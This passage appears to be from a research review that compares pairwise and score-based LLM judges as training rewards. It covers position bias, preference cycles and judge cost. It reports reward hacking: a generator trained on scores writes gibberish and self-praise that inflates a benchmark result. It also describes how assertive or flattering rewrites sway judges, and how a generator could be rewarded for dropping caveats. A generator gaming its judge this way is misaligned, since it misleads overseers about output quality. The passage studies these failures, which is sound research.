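*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested comparison on Chinese writing tasks with a 32-billion-parameter generator. Its judge reads two texts, writes criteria and a critique, and gives each text a score from 0 to 10. The training program picks one of the generator's answers at random as a temporary reference. Every answer that outscores it gets a reward of +1, and the others get −1.

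Averaged over all possible references, an answer's reward is roughly twice its win rate, minus 1. The method therefore approximates win rates with less computation but more noise. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and it discards prompts for which nearly all the rewards have the same sign.

The alternative was ordinary GRPO with a scalar reward model, which gives each text one score. Jia and colleagues ran both methods on an untuned base model and on a model already fine-tuned for writing.

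| Starting model and reward | In-house writing test | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 1.23 | 6.89 |
| Base model, scores | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Base model, comparisons | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| Fine-tuned model, no further training | 3.31 | 8.56 |
| Fine-tuned model, scores | 3.69 | 8.77 |
| Fine-tuned model, comparisons | 3.93 | 8.68 |

The base model trained on scores began writing gibberish early in training, yet it got the highest WritingBench result in the table. It scored low on the in-house test, which uses another scalar reward model, so such a model can detect this kind of failure.

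Training on scores also made the base model's texts longer, averaging 1,872 against 1,292 with comparisons. Much of the extra length was self-praise about how well the text met the request, which averaged 417 with scores and 58 with comparisons.

The advantage was much smaller for the fine-tuned model. On 166 prompts, human raters preferred the version trained on comparisons 28 times and the version trained on scores 18 times, and rated the other 120 pairs equal. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance nearly one time in five.

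The pairwise judge was, surprisingly, less accurate than the scalar model, agreeing with human preferences on 57.5% of creative-writing pairs compared with 64.7%. A judge's accuracy on ordinary texts may therefore be a poor predictor of how badly a generator can exploit it. But the two systems differ in too many ways to credit comparison alone. The pairwise judge wrote critiques and learned from about 10,000 selected pairs, while the scalar model learned from 200,000. The systems also used different rules for turning verdicts into updates.

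*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of ranking more cleanly by keeping the reward model the same. Of eight answers to a prompt, the highest-scoring gets an advantage of +2, the lowest −2, and the rest evenly spaced values in between. Apart from scale, this is the same as using win rates calculated from the scores.

The experiments used generators with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on summarization and chat. Ranking led to higher rewards than GRPO, and a separate language model chose the rank-trained generators' answers over GRPO's at most stages of training. In one run, the rank-trained generator reached GRPO's final validation reward by step 100. At that point, the language model chose its answers over those of the final GRPO generator 52% of the time.

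Larger updates may account for some of this speed. With eight answers, the average squared advantage is 1.71 under ranking and 1 under GRPO, which is similar to raising the learning rate by about 30%. The higher reward is not evidence against gaming, because both generators were trained to raise that reward.

Choi and colleagues also give nearly the opposite rationale from Wang and colleagues. They want to amplify small differences, because they consider a reward model's ordering more reliable than the distances between its scores. This helps if the model mostly orders nearly equal answers correctly, but if that order is mostly noise, ranking amplifies the noise too.

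### How comparison can magnify a superficial difference

Comparison can also make a judge easier to mislead. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two answers a language model preferred. Another model was then told to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts. The judge changed its preference in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers, and in about 9% when it scored each one separately. The rates were almost the same for all three kinds of rewriting.

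A low rate of changes does not prove that a judge is good, since a judge that gave every answer a 5 would never change a score. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran another test with formatting instructions that a program could check. When they made the worse answer more assertive, pairwise judges picked the better answer much less often, while the accuracy of scoring each answer separately stayed about the same.

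Judges rarely declare a tie when comparing two answers side by side. When both answers followed the instructions equally well, the four judges gave them identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, although their instructions allowed ties.

Suppose two answers are equally good, but a judge's impression is 5.0 for the plain one and 5.2 for the assertive one. On a scale of whole numbers, both get a 5. In a direct comparison, the assertive answer wins by 0.2, and a win-rate reward counts that small difference as a full win. A generator's answers to one prompt are often about equally good, so tone could decide many of the comparisons it learns from.

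In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) liken this to a job interview in which the interviewer must choose between two engineers and may pick the more fluent speaker, even if the other has stronger technical skills. They tested judges on ordinary pairs of answers and on adversarial pairs, in which the worse answer looks good but does not follow the instruction. The table shows how often the judges agreed with people.

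| Judge | Ordinary pairs: separate scores / comparison | Adversarial pairs: separate scores / comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.6% / 60.7% | 52.4% / 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% / 67.2% | 78.1% / 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% / 67.9% | 82.8% / 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% / 69.4% | 87.8% / 85.9% |

Comparison helped every judge on ordinary pairs but hurt them all on adversarial ones, though the harm was small for GPT-4o, the strongest judge in the table. The adversarial results matter more for training, because reinforcement learning searches for outputs that the judge rates highly, and these may come to resemble the adversarial answers.

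Jeong and colleagues read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the explanation correctly described the weakness of the answer the judge then chose. GPT-3.5's accuracy on adversarial pairs rose from 36% to 54% when it analysed each answer separately before comparing them, but GPT-4o's hardly changed.

These judges are now old, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested newer ones. It found that they are no longer swayed by the name of a well-known model or a claim that most people prefer an answer, but are still swayed by wordiness, emotional tone and appeals to authority.

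### Scorers trained on preferences

A judge that scores answers separately can still be fooled. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a sound answer and a flawed one that imitates its strengths. Some of the flawed answers cite false authority, leave out steps of reasoning or answer a slightly different question. In the legal and policy questions, the two answers are almost equally long, so a judge cannot identify the flawed one by its length.

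Eight scalar reward models scored the sound answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was much lower in some categories. When the flawed answer left out appropriate caveats, one 3-billion-parameter model scored the sound answer higher only 21% of the time. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, averaged 79.9%, below the 84.1% of the best model, which had 8 billion.

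Developers commonly train scalar reward models on pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry loss, as *IRPM* (2026) notes, so learning from comparisons does not remove such flaws. A generator trained on the scorer that penalizes caveats would be rewarded for dropping them, even if its reward were a win rate. The benchmark does not include judges that read two answers together, so it cannot show whether they would do better.

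Training on comparisons can also distort the distances between scores. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) first trained an image scorer by rewarding it with the Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred image wins. Widening the gap between the preferred image's score and the other's always raises that probability, so the scores drifted towards the two ends of the scale. When people disagree about which image is better, the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a finite gap, but a reward equal to the probability has no such optimum. Bai and colleagues solved the problem by not rewarding increases in the gap beyond a set margin.

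### Order effects

A pairwise judge may favour an answer because of where it appears. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) separates this effect from real preference by asking in both orders. Verdicts run from +2, if the answer in the first position is much better, to −2, if the one in the second position is. Let q be the judge's preference for a particular answer and b its preference for the first position. With that answer first, the verdict is q + b. With it second, the verdict is −q + b. Therefore

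q = (first verdict − second verdict) / 2 and b = (first verdict + second verdict) / 2.

If the verdicts are +2 and 0, then q and b are both 1, so the judge prefers the answer and also favours the first position. If they are +1 and +1, then q is 0 and the apparent preference comes entirely from the order.

In recent results, position bias depends heavily on the judge. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found none in any of its 2026 language-model judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50% for 21 judges. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 908 pairs when the order changed, and in 794 of them it chose the second position both times. Small, cheap judges, which developers can most easily afford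 for the many comparisons in a training run, tend to have the strongest bias.

A generator cannot exploit position bias if the training program randomizes the order of the answers. The bias still weakens the reward. If a judge picks the second answer regardless of quality in 30% of comparisons and the better answer in the rest, the better answer wins only 85% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues designed their network to avoid the problem. It produces one number for each order, s₁₂ and s₂₁, and the probability that the first picture wins is σ((s₁₂ − s₂₁)/2). Swapping the pictures reverses the sign of the difference, so their probabilities of winning always add up to 1. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a text system for role-play that runs the judge on each pair in both orders and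 discards the pair if the verdicts conflict. The system also corrects for length, so a winning answer twice as long as the shortest winner gets half the reward.

Scoring answers separately does not fully avoid order effects. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that some judges favour certain scores because of where those scores appear in the list of options. Averaging over different orders removed this bias but improved agreement with people only for strongly biased judges.

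### Cycles of preference

A judge that reads two answers together can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for example if it picks whichever answer is better on more of three criteria.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on accuracy and clarity. B beats C on accuracy and detail. C beats A on clarity and detail.

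Tripathi and colleagues found such inconsistencies in 10.8% of samples with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 7.6% with a 70-billion-parameter one. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that position bias is a major cause and that rankings can depend on the choice of baseline model.

The effect on training depends on how the program uses the verdicts. If it compares all three answers with each other, each wins one of its two comparisons, so every win rate is 0.5 and the generator learns nothing. If it compares the others with a single reference, the result depends on which answer is the reference. With A as the reference, C gets the reward and B the penalty. With B as the reference, A gets the reward and C the penalty.

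If a judge prefers C to A, B to C and A to B, the generator could keep cycling among them even though the judge never changes. When most of the generator's answers resemble A, an occasional C wins most of its comparisons, so training makes C more common. Once C dominates, B starts to win, and then A again. None of the studies here reports this with a fixed judge, but freezing the judge would not by itself prevent it, because their rewards depend on the other answers in the group.

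### The cost of comparing

Scoring G answers takes G calls to the judge, while comparing every pair takes G(G − 1)/2 calls, or G(G − 1) if each pair is judged in both orders. Several designs avoid comparing every pair.

| Method | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score each answer | 8 | 16 |
| Compare all pairs, one order | 28 | 120 |
| Compare all pairs, both orders | 56 | 240 |
| Compare the others with one reference | 7 | 15 |
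| Split the group into pairs, both orders | 8 | 16 |
| Rank the whole group in one call | 1 | 1 |

Jia and colleagues use a single reference, and Cao and colleagues split the group into random pairs. Both methods take about as much computation as scoring, but each answer's reward depends on one opponent. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has the judge read all the answers at once, score each one and rank them.

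The extra time can be moderate if the judge handles many requests in parallel. Wang and colleagues trained on four groups of images per step. With eight images per group, computing win rates took 112 requests instead of 32, and the time spent on rewards rose from 3 to 7 seconds per step. With 16 images per group, requests rose from 64 to 480 and the time from 5 to 22 seconds.

The design of the judge also affects how much compute it needs. In Zhang and colleagues' judge, a large image network processes each picture separately, and a small network compares the outputs in pairs. For 16 pictures, the large network runs only 16 times, even though the small one compares all 120 pairs.

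A cheaper judge may bring back order effects. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* tested eight typed decision models, which return a verdict and a probability but no explanation. At the median, they cost about 37 times less than a 2026 language-model judge and answered about six times as fast, but all eight had a position bias. Running each comparison in both orders would double their cost, which would still be about 18 times less than the language-model judge's.
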